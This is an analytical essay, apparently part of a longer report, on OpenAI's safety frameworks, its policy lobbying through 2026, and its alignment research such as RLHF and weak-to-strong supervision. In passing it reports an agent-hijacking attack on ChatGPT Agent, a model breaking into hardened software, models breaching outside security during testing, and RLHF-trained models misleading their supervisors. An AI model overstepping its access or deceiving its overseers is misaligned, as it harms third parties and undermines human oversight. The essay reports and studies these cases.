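OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic, but it is less clear that OpenAI copied the idea. Three months is a short time to write such a policy from scratch, and the British government had asked leading developers for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI may both have been responding to the same pressure.

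The order of publication is a problem for the Charter's claim. In September 2023, OpenAI had the most capable public model, Anthropic had a weaker one, and METR, a small group of evaluators, had none. Yet Anthropic and METR produced the template that most of the industry now uses for its safety frameworks. Anthropic was still a frontier developer, and METR's staff had gained some of their experience by testing GPT-4 with access that OpenAI gave them. That makes a frontier model useful for writing such rules, but it does not show that an organization must have the leading model to write them.

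### GPT-4.1 and the adjustment clause

On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not at the frontier and would not get one. This was defensible, because OpenAI already had stronger models and released o3, with a card, two days later. But OpenAI alone decided which models counted as frontier, so it could exempt a model by classifying it as non-frontier. It posted some of GPT-4.1's safety scores on a website the following month. Google was also lax that spring, publishing the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the model became available.

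On the 15th OpenAI published the second version of its framework, which says it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm first that the risks had really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer. The paper *The Conscience Fallacy* (November 2026) still cites this version.

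A sensible argument for the clause is that one developer can prevent little alone, as GPT-2 had already shown. Anthropic reserved a similar right in a footnote to its own policy in October 2024, so OpenAI's clause was not unusual.

If several companies have such clauses, each can loosen its rules in response to the least careful of them, and each decides for itself whether the conditions hold. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can loosen its rules, but the rival's standard might be very low. The clause means that a less careful developer can lead OpenAI to lower its standards, whereas the Charter assumed that a careful company at the frontier would raise other developers' standards.

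OpenAI handled Astra better than the clause might suggest. Although Anthropic's Mythos had shown comparable hacking abilities months earlier, OpenAI responded to its own model's Critical rating by adding safeguards. It encrypted copies of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, and paused internal projects until they met the new rules. It also announced the rating before release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had faulted the company for not committing to alert anyone if a model reached that level. The safeguards took computing power and research time, so they are much stronger evidence of commitment than publishing a card.

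### What became law

Governments have since made parts of both practices mandatory. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing with legislators to bring its text close to California's. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it as a recognized way to meet binding duties under the AI Act.

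| Rule | Safety framework | Report on a new model | Serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish one, follow it and review it every year | Public, at release, with a summary of catastrophic risks and of outside evaluators' role | Report to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | Much the same as in California | Report to the state within 72 hours |
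| EU code of practice | Developers of the riskiest models write one and send it to the EU's AI Office | Goes to the AI Office before release, with a public summary where needed | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

SB 53 is unusually explicit about drawing on existing practice. A developer can meet the reporting duty by including the required information in "a system card or model card". The law also states the California legislature's reasoning, in a passage reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a collection of safety rules and cases. The legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks "an industry best practice", but that some were not reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

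Under that finding, the credit belongs to the major developers together, and the rest of the evidence also points to a consensus. The phrase "system card or model card" covers both Google's term and the one OpenAI popularized. The duty to write a framework resembles Anthropic's policy at least as much as OpenAI's. The EU code also calls for things OpenAI's framework was not designed to provide, such as reports to a regulator. OpenAI now has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its regulatory obligations, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. Even OpenAI, which came to support both state laws, credited an "emerging consensus" in *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026).

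If OpenAI had never published a system card or a framework, legislators could still have modeled both duties on what Google, Meta and Anthropic did. But they would have had more trouble calling them best practice if the maker of ChatGPT had refused to take part. OpenAI's most useful contribution to these laws may have been to follow a rule that others had written. The value of doing so depended on OpenAI's prominence, which supports the weak reading of the Charter, on which a place at the frontier merely helps.

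### Can a company grade itself?

One objection is that a report changes little when its author chooses the tests, sets the pass marks and announces the result. Much in the Astra card supports this objection. To judge whether the model had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests with provisional pass marks, most of them informed by its own discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks and found none that met the criteria OpenAI used. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group then made a recommendation, the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient, and OpenAI published a summary of the internal report behind that decision.

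Outside testers do not fully solve the problem, because they depend on the company for access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI 64 percent for its commitments to disclose test results, behind Anthropic's 77 percent and ahead of Google DeepMind's 43 percent. But all twelve companies it compared scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression.

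Still, OpenAI did not always grade itself leniently. Irregular saw Astra succeed against many targets but never against a fully hardened one. On that evidence alone, OpenAI could have argued that the model fell short of Critical, which requires attacks on well-protected systems. Its own staff then had Astra attack a hardened browser and an operating system without expert guidance. The model broke into a test build of the browser after 29 hours and the official release 12 hours later, and it took control of the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI published these results and accepted the Critical rating and its restrictions.

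Written rules help even when the company applies them itself. Because OpenAI defined its Critical risk level in advance, it cannot easily change the definition after building a valuable model that meets it. Detailed results also let outsiders find mistakes and compare one model with the next, which a general assurance of safety would not. The law now requires some of these disclosures, and in California a false statement can bring a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

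The developer still decides whether to release a model. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, conceded in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules", and called for mandatory standards and independent assessment. The EU code generally expects developers to bring in outside evaluators for the riskiest models. California only requires large developers to disclose the extent to which such evaluators were involved, and they may report that none were.

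## Access to governments and standards bodies

Lehane's call for mandatory standards was one of many requests OpenAI has made of governments since 2022. Officials have nearly always listened, but they have less often done what OpenAI asked, and several of its successes made rules looser. Assessing each request therefore requires knowing what OpenAI wanted, what the government adopted, and whether the result was stricter or looser than the alternative.

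### Licenses in Washington, an exception in Brussels

Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, two months after the release of GPT-4. He proposed a federal agency to license AI development above a certain level of capability and revoke the licenses of companies that broke its safety standards, but Congress never created it. At the hearing, he also asked for independent audits and for tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself. One senator asked whether Altman would be qualified to run such a regime himself.

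In July 2023, the Biden administration settled for promises from OpenAI and six other companies. At the White House, they agreed to have people inside and outside their companies test new models before release, to protect model weights and to report publicly on what their models could do. The promises covered only models more powerful than those already available and carried no penalties. They were stricter than the few existing rules but much looser than a license. With GPT-4, OpenAI had already done most of what it promised, so it gave up little by signing. An executive order that October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

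OpenAI wanted less regulation from the EU, which was drafting an AI Act that puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some officials wanted to count general-purpose models among them. In a 2022 paper for EU officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Billy Perrigo published the paper in Time a month after Altman's testimony. By then the European Parliament had adopted a text that left general-purpose models out of the high-risk category, as Microsoft and Google had also urged. The text gave the makers of these models separate duties instead, and the final Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess risks and report serious incidents.

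OpenAI's argument had some merit, because most uses of a text generator are harmless. But in the same month that Altman asked senators to introduce AI licensing, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. He withdrew the threat within days.

### Testing agreements

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI has a similar arrangement with the UK AI Security Institute. Both agreements are voluntary, and neither lets the testers stop a release.

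Testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute has produced some of the most concrete safety gains in OpenAI's dealings with governments. In 2025, CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and combined them into an attack that took over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the problem within one business day. The British institute looked for ways around OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. In its post on shared standards, OpenAI credited the two institutes with "concrete improvements in our systems".

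Here, though, governments influenced OpenAI more than OpenAI influenced them. OpenAI gave two new public bodies early access, which let them gain experience with the strongest models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which signed on the same day, could have offered that without a model worth testing.

### Against state laws, then for some of them

Also in August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. It would also have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote in a letter that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive engineers out of California. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that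 the letter did not criticize a single provision. Anthropic, which had won amendments to the bill, said its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that OpenAI had opposed. Google, Meta and many investors had also opposed it, so how much OpenAI contributed to the veto is uncertain. The veto clearly left AI developers with looser rules than the bill would have, and it blocked mandatory audits, which Altman had asked the U.S. Senate for sixteen months earlier.

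In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the Trump administration that companies voluntarily share their models with federal testers in return for relief from state AI laws. This would have replaced binding rules with optional ones. Two months later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, although he had proposed a very similar requirement in 2023. Congress did not grant the companies relief from state laws, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill.

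OpenAI then tried to shape the state laws. In its August 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, it asked California to align with the standards that the federal government was adopting, and warned that a patchwork of state rules would help Chinese competitors. SB 53 went a small way toward this by letting the state accept equivalent federal rules on incident reporting. Curi (2026) wrote in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* that OpenAI had influenced the transparency laws of both California and New York. If so, that influence did not clearly favor safety. SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have, and New York's negotiators cut the maximum fine for a first violation of the RAISE Act from $10 million to $1 million. Still, these were the first American laws to bind frontier developers, and passing a weaker law may do more good than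 having a stronger bill vetoed.

### Money from the company's leaders

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections). The group started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, and it campaigns against state AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman and his wife Anna also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump, and Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund.

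OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) stated that the company had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns, and that it neither directed the super PAC Leading the Future nor had any view into its operations. It added that the Brockmans were acting in a personal capacity. That is a real legal distinction, but a legislator deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill has to consider the money of OpenAI's president as well as the statements of its lobbyists. The two have sometimes conflicted. OpenAI now supports the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future set out to defeat the bill's sponsor.

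### The June 2026 blueprint

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that put the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of evaluating frontier models. OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules the same week. It wanted CAISI, a civilian office in the Commerce Department, to do the evaluations (Farrell, 2026, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*). Altman visited the White House and met leaders of both parties that week. He publicly endorsed the order, writing that it "gets the balance right", while Lehane told Politico that OpenAI would try to persuade Trump to hand the evaluations to CAISI.

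The choice of agency affects how strict the system is likely to become. The policy analyst Dean Ball argued that secret testing could become a licensing system in practice, and that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency would prevent this. The blueprint would have made CAISI's evaluations mandatory for the most capable models but allowed the agency only to recommend safeguards, not to block a release. It also called for independent audits, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and security for model weights. In exchange, federal law would override state laws on the same risks.

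The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought the blueprint was much better than expected and worth negotiating over. His main worry was that states would permanently give up their power over frontier risks in exchange for federal rules that Congress might weaken before passing and the government might not enforce. He thought even billion-dollar fines would probably be too small to make frontier AI companies comply. He was less troubled by CAISI's lack of a veto, because he expected the executive branch to step in if a test produced alarming results.

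OpenAI agreed to release GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Hashim, Irwin and Ford judge in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that by December the administration was in effect approving advanced models before release. Government approval was therefore the firmest control on OpenAI's releases in 2026, though the company had not asked for it and Altman had called it disastrous a year earlier.

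### Mandatory rules and voluntary accords

*The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, July 2026) set out a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which large states would pass matching laws, creating a national standard that Congress could later adopt. Lehane accepted published safety frameworks, incident reports, and independent audits of the kind Illinois had just added in SB 315. He also warned states against "policy creep" and wanted them to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

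Two months later, in his September post, Lehane asked Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned and endorsed four more California bills. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent assessors of AI risk, and AB 1405 sets standards for AI auditors. SB 1119 protects young users of companion chatbots, and AB 1864 makes companies that synthesize genes follow federal screening standards. He said OpenAI had previously declined to back some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

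That is a real change of position toward stricter rules, but it came too late to affect the bills' contents because all four had already passed the legislature. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that Newsom had signed two of them the day before, although OpenAI's post described all four as still on their way to him.

In Congress, OpenAI's choice of bills drew suspicion. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive of talks in the Senate Commerce Committee that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would let the industry police itself. The next day, Lehane backed parts of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require independent audits of the largest developers. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent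 audits of AI models*, this was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of that kind. The June blueprint had asked for such audits in principle, but this time OpenAI supported specific language in a bill that could pass.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's preferred name for AI), a one-page agreement rather than a law. It calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "police yourselves". In December, the signatories each agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal safety-monitoring team by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by the end of January. But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors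 to ‘monitor model safety’*, noted that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

By then, members of Congress had proposed three bills that go further than OpenAI's blueprint. The table compares them, using the analysis by Hashim and colleagues.

| Proposal | Who examines models | Power to block a release | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
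| OpenAI's blueprint (June) | CAISI, plus independent assessors | No | Overridden where they cover the same risks |
| White House accord (September) | Auditors hired by each company | No | Unaffected |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Yes | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations, with government approval before release | Yes | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Kept |

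The MONITOR Act is the closest to Altman's 2023 proposal. The SAFE AI Act is the strictest and the only one with formal sponsors from both parties, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI's own plan is now more lenient than these bills, but six months earlier it was stricter than anything in federal law.

### Abroad

Altman proposed a US-led international forum in July, after executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind met G7 leaders in France. The forum would set standards, analyze risks impartially and share the technology with nations and companies that follow the rules. He compared it to the bodies that oversee aviation safety and civilian nuclear energy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted something more prescriptive, closer to the US aviation regulator. Analysts at the Brookings Institution advised the G7 to accept the industry's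 offer only if the resulting agreement was enforceable. SiliconANGLE pointed out that enforcement would be hard because inspectors can examine an aircraft but cannot easily see what a company is training in a data center.

In September Altman took the idea to the UN Security Council and told its members that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Amodei also spoke. Trump rejected a global approach (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*). Altman's plan depends on the United States leading it, which it was unwilling to do, so his access to the council did not get him the policy he wanted.

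France had more success with a smaller group. On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the Call set no deadlines or common risk limits, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Call is weaker than the EU's rules, which already bind OpenAI in Europe. OpenAI says in its policy agenda that it was the first American company to sign the EU's code of practice.

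### Standards bodies

Companies can also agree on technical standards among themselves, which regulators often adopt later. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 to develop and share safety practices. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Membership is limited to companies that build frontier models, so OpenAI could not have gained its seat through advocacy alone.

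OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation in 2026 under the Linux Foundation. International standards for AI are often too general for an inspector to apply, so Appia plans to turn them into specific criteria that outside assessors can check. The aim is for one country's regulator to be able to rely on an assessment made in another. If this works, it could help the auditors whom the White House accord and the new state laws require. It is too early to say whether anyone will use the criteria. Helping to write them does not require a leading model, and the Linux Foundation has coordinated shared technical work for decades without one.

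Joining standards bodies also benefits a company commercially, because it can steer the criteria it helps write toward tests it already runs. Those tests may still be good, but this is a reason to include people from outside the industry in writing the criteria.

### Whom the rules would bind

Critics of OpenAI's September proposals made a similar point about legislation. The Next Web argued that the rules would protect established companies from competition, because a well-resourced frontier laboratory already does everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. It had also reported that the government's rules for reviewing frontier models were secret and that only the established companies had read them.

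OpenAI replies that the duties should fall only on the "handful" of well-funded laboratories that build the most capable systems, not on startups or researchers far from the frontier. This mostly answers the worry about small companies. It is less convincing for a growing company, which would face the full cost on reaching the frontier, just as it became a serious competitor to OpenAI. But exempting challengers would defeat the purpose, because a company whose model can break into hardened software is dangerous whether it is new or established. The fairer remedy is to publish the criteria and make the tests affordable. Licensing, which Altman proposed in 2023 and later dropped, would have been easier to abuse than audits, because a licensing agency can keep a newcomer out altogether.

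The Associated Press story *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News, cited analysts and former government evaluators who thought the two companies were seeking public favor before listing on the stock market. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of threats to humanity drew attention away from present dangers such as AI in warfare. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and pointed to the pause in training its most advanced models.

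The more damaging criticism is that OpenAI has said different things to different audiences. It asked senators to require licenses while seeking lighter treatment in Brussels, and it praised audits in 2023 but in 2024 opposed a bill that required them. Lehane said OpenAI's position changed in 2026 because of what the models could now do. That is plausible, but it does not explain why OpenAI's support for regulation was so much weaker in 2024 than Altman's had been in 2023, when models were less capable.

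### Applying the four tests

OpenAI started few of these policies. Altman's idea of a licensing agency was not new, and at the same hearing the psychologist Gary Marcus also called for a body to review AI systems for safety. SB 1047 included audits two years before OpenAI endorsed them in Congress. The testing agreements and the Frontier Model Forum were joint efforts from the beginning. "Reverse federalism" is OpenAI's own label, but New York and Illinois were following California, whose law Anthropic, but not OpenAI, had endorsed before it passed.

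There is little evidence that rivals copied OpenAI's positions. OpenAI usually acted after Anthropic on state laws, and the White House itself convened the accord's six signatories.

OpenAI's record is weakest on supporting rules that would burden it. It opposed SB 1047, which would have exposed it to lawsuits, and backed the California bills of 2026 after they had passed. In a partial exception, it asked for a law requiring developers to promptly notify any organization whose security their models had breached during development or testing. OpenAI's own models had recently done this, so the requirement would embarrass the company.

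Governments would probably have acted in most cases without OpenAI. The administration's controls on releases followed Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos, and the December bills go beyond what OpenAI requested. OpenAI's support may have led to some measures being adopted sooner, particularly independent audits, because legislators can more easily defend a rule that the best-known AI company says it can accept. The testing agreements are the most likely to have come earlier because of OpenAI, although the institutes would still have had one partner without it, since Anthropic was willing to sign.

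### What opened the doors

OpenAI's access began before it had most of its fame and money. Its staff met European Commission officials about the AI Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT, when the company was known mainly to people who followed AI. GPT-3 was enough to get that meeting. When Vice President Kamala Harris invited four chief executives to the White House in May 2023, one was Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which had few users and a weaker model than OpenAI's. Technical standing clearly counted, but a company did not need the best model to get access.

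ChatGPT's national prominence probably explains the tone of Altman's first Senate hearing better than GPT-4's benchmark scores do. OpenAI spent only about $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023, so money did not get him that audience. Spending has mattered more since then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year before, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. OpenAI also hired people who already had connections. In September its new head of policy for the Northeast was Jessica Schumer, a former Amazon policy executive and a daughter of the Senate's Democratic leader.

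Organizations without a frontier model took part in many of the same hearings, briefings and agreements. Marcus and an IBM executive testified beside Altman in 2023. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, was due to brief the Security Council with Altman and Amodei, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. Nvidia signed the White House accord because it makes AI chips.

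Money and connections also serve aims other than safety. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes a campaign OpenAI plans for after the midterm elections, which would press Congress for "speed limits" on AI while also trying to get people to call data centers "AI compute campuses".

Only a few kinds of access required having a frontier model. Government testers need frontier models to examine, the Frontier Model Forum requires its members to have one, and officials writing a testing framework want to hear from the companies whose models they will examine. OpenAI gained all three kinds of access by being among the leading developers, as did Anthropic and Google.

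## Alignment research on the company's own models

In its 2023 statement of plans for AGI, OpenAI argued that frontier models matter for safety research, writing that "our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models." It called the separation of safety from capabilities a false dichotomy, but added that safety work had to progress faster relative to capabilities.

In September, Pachocki (2026) repeated the argument in *An Alien Mind*. He wrote that OpenAI's advances in alignment (getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend) had mostly come alongside general advances in AI. His examples were reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

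Some alignment research may need only strong models, which universities and nonprofits can rent or download. Other research may need the strongest models in existence, often before their release, and only their developers have those. The Charter's claim depends on how much of OpenAI's best work needed the strongest models.

### Human feedback

RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games. People can recognize a good backflip, but it is hard to write a formula that rewards one. So in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the robot's controller trained to get high scores from it. People then compared new clips, and the cycle repeated.

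The reward model gives each clip a total score, R₁ or R₂, and estimates the probability that a person prefers the first clip as exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal scores mean even odds, much as in chess ratings. Most tasks took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time, and the backflip took about an hour. The time needed was short enough to be practical because people judged less than 1 percent of what the system did.

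This work didn't need a frontier language model. Three of the paper's six authors worked at DeepMind, and other researchers had been training systems on human ratings for years. The paper's contribution was making this approach work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, which often continued a user's text instead of doing what the user asked. They called the result InstructGPT and trained it in three steps:

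1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. This used about 33,000 prompts.
3. The model practiced on another 31,000 prompts, and the reward model scored its answers.

Contractors preferred answers from the largest InstructGPT model to those from GPT-3 85 percent of the time. They also preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should rely only on a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

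The safety gains were narrower. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3, and it usually obeyed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledged that they had aligned the model with the preferences of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time.

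The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model was smaller than the full GPT-2, which two master's students had already reproduced, so an outside group could have trained something like it. But that group would have lacked OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts and showed the researchers what people wanted from a language model. OpenAI had those customers because GPT-3 was ahead of its rivals.

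RLHF spread further than any of OpenAI's other alignment research. DeepMind and Anthropic were using it on their own assistants by 2022, and it became a standard step in training chatbots. It spread partly through people as well as papers, since Anthropic's Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 study.

### The dispute over RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes models do what customers ask, which also makes them easier to sell. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. That month, Christiano (2023) defended the work he had done at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*.

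He argued that the simplest plausible plans for alignment have people judge what an AI system does and train it on their judgments. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought human judgment was too expensive for this, so they took little interest in the approach's deeper problems, such as a model that behaves well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise. Once RLHF worked, researchers could study its failures in real systems. They could also use it in more ambitious methods, such as having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge.

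Christiano accepted that RLHF made AI more useful but thought it had little effect on revenue at the time. He wrote that imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was worth money. He also thought that keeping models awkward to use would lead people to underestimate them, and that a more abrupt catch-up would follow.

His main critic in the discussion that followed replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The critic said ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft, and compared the effect to adding $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. The critic also doubted that RLHF would have been developed anyway, because among developers focused on capabilities, only Anthropic had built its own RLHF system, and many of its staff came from OpenAI.

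Christiano replied that other differences mattered much more. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to converse directly with end users and made it much easier for people to try, and the public had not realized how good language models had become. He thought training on examples of good conversations would have had nearly the same effect. Critics pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. They believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, in which case it would be an example of the alternative, but they were guessing from outside the company.

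Both sides offered estimates, though not all of the same thing.

| Source | Cause | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | An extra $10 billion of investment, or 2 to 5 percent of the total | One to two weeks |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | One to four weeks |
| His critic | ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | 8 to 16 weeks |

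The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which implies that RLHF itself made AI arrive at least four to eight weeks sooner. Both sides said their estimates were guesses. The estimates differ less than the tone of the argument suggests, and both imply that RLHF sped up AI's arrival.

OpenAI's own research supports the critics' view that RLHF mattered a lot commercially. Ouyang and colleagues found that it did more to make models helpful than a hundredfold increase in size, and Pachocki called it key to training early AI assistants. Christiano is more convincing than the critics when he argues that others would have used it soon anyway, because any company selling a language model wants it to follow instructions. If so, OpenAI's early work did less good as well as less harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, but that applies to the harm as well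 as the good.

Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by teaching models to avoid whatever looks bad to a human judge. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that it produces realistic examples of models misleading their supervisors, which they need to study. His reply is reasonable for researchers, but less so for a company that sees a well-behaved product and concludes that the problem is gone.

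The estimates in weeks also leave out the critic's main worry, that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race and make regulation harder. Christiano conceded that the stronger case for harm was that people worried about AI had helped to train language models at all. That concession bears on the Charter, which asks such people to train advanced models.

### Weak supervisors, strong models

RLHF depends on people telling good answers from bad ones, which they may be unable to do with a system much smarter than they are. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) looked for a way to study this problem before such systems existed. They worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded the following year.

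OpenAI researchers used a small model in place of a human supervisor. They trained it on correct answers and had it label new examples. Then they trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They also trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers, and treated its score as the ceiling. They measured how much of the gap between the small model's score and the ceiling was recovered by the strong model trained on the small model's labels. If the small model scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and that strong model scores 75, it has recovered half of the gap.

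On 22 sets of language tasks, GPT-4 trained by a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. It recovered nearly 80 percent when an extra term in training rewarded confident answers, even those that contradicted the supervisor. GPT-4 apparently had abilities on these tasks that it could not have learned from its supervisor. Results were much worse when it was trained to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, the skill RLHF relies on. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

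The researchers also warned that their test might be easier than supervising a future system. GPT-4 had read human writing about these tasks, while a future system may know things no human has written down. It may also be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a small model's.

This study gives little support to OpenAI's argument. Burns and colleagues saw it as an advantage that their setup works with any pair of weak and strong models and doesn't need expensive, state-of-the-art ones. They published code, and other researchers took up the question. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived mathematical limits on the student's performance. It found that the supervisor's quality matters greatly and that training too long on weak labels makes the student copy their errors.

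### Teaching a model its rules

A model trained with RLHF has to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach it the rules directly. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then gave the model the relevant safety policy along with each prompt and recorded its reasoning about the policy. Next, it removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the prompts and recorded reasoning, so that the model learned to recall the policy unaided. Finally, a reward model with access to the policies scored the model's answers.

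OpenAI used this method for o1, and no human had to write or label the answers. It reported that o1 refused more malicious requests than GPT-4o and leading models from Anthropic and Google, and refused fewer harmless ones. OpenAI presented this as a case of better capabilities improving safety, and the claim is fair because the method depends on the model's ability to reason about a policy.

The idea had a precedent in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, which uses written principles to judge a model's answers during training. Thezvi noted the resemblance in *On Deliberative Alignment*. OpenAI changed the approach by having the model learn the text and consult it while answering. Few other developers had a reasoning model on which to try this until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model. However, OpenAI's version relied on private data and an expensive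 training process, so outsiders could reproduce the idea more easily than the results. They were still studying it when *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) tried to make such models safer by tracing unsafe behavior to the underlying base model.

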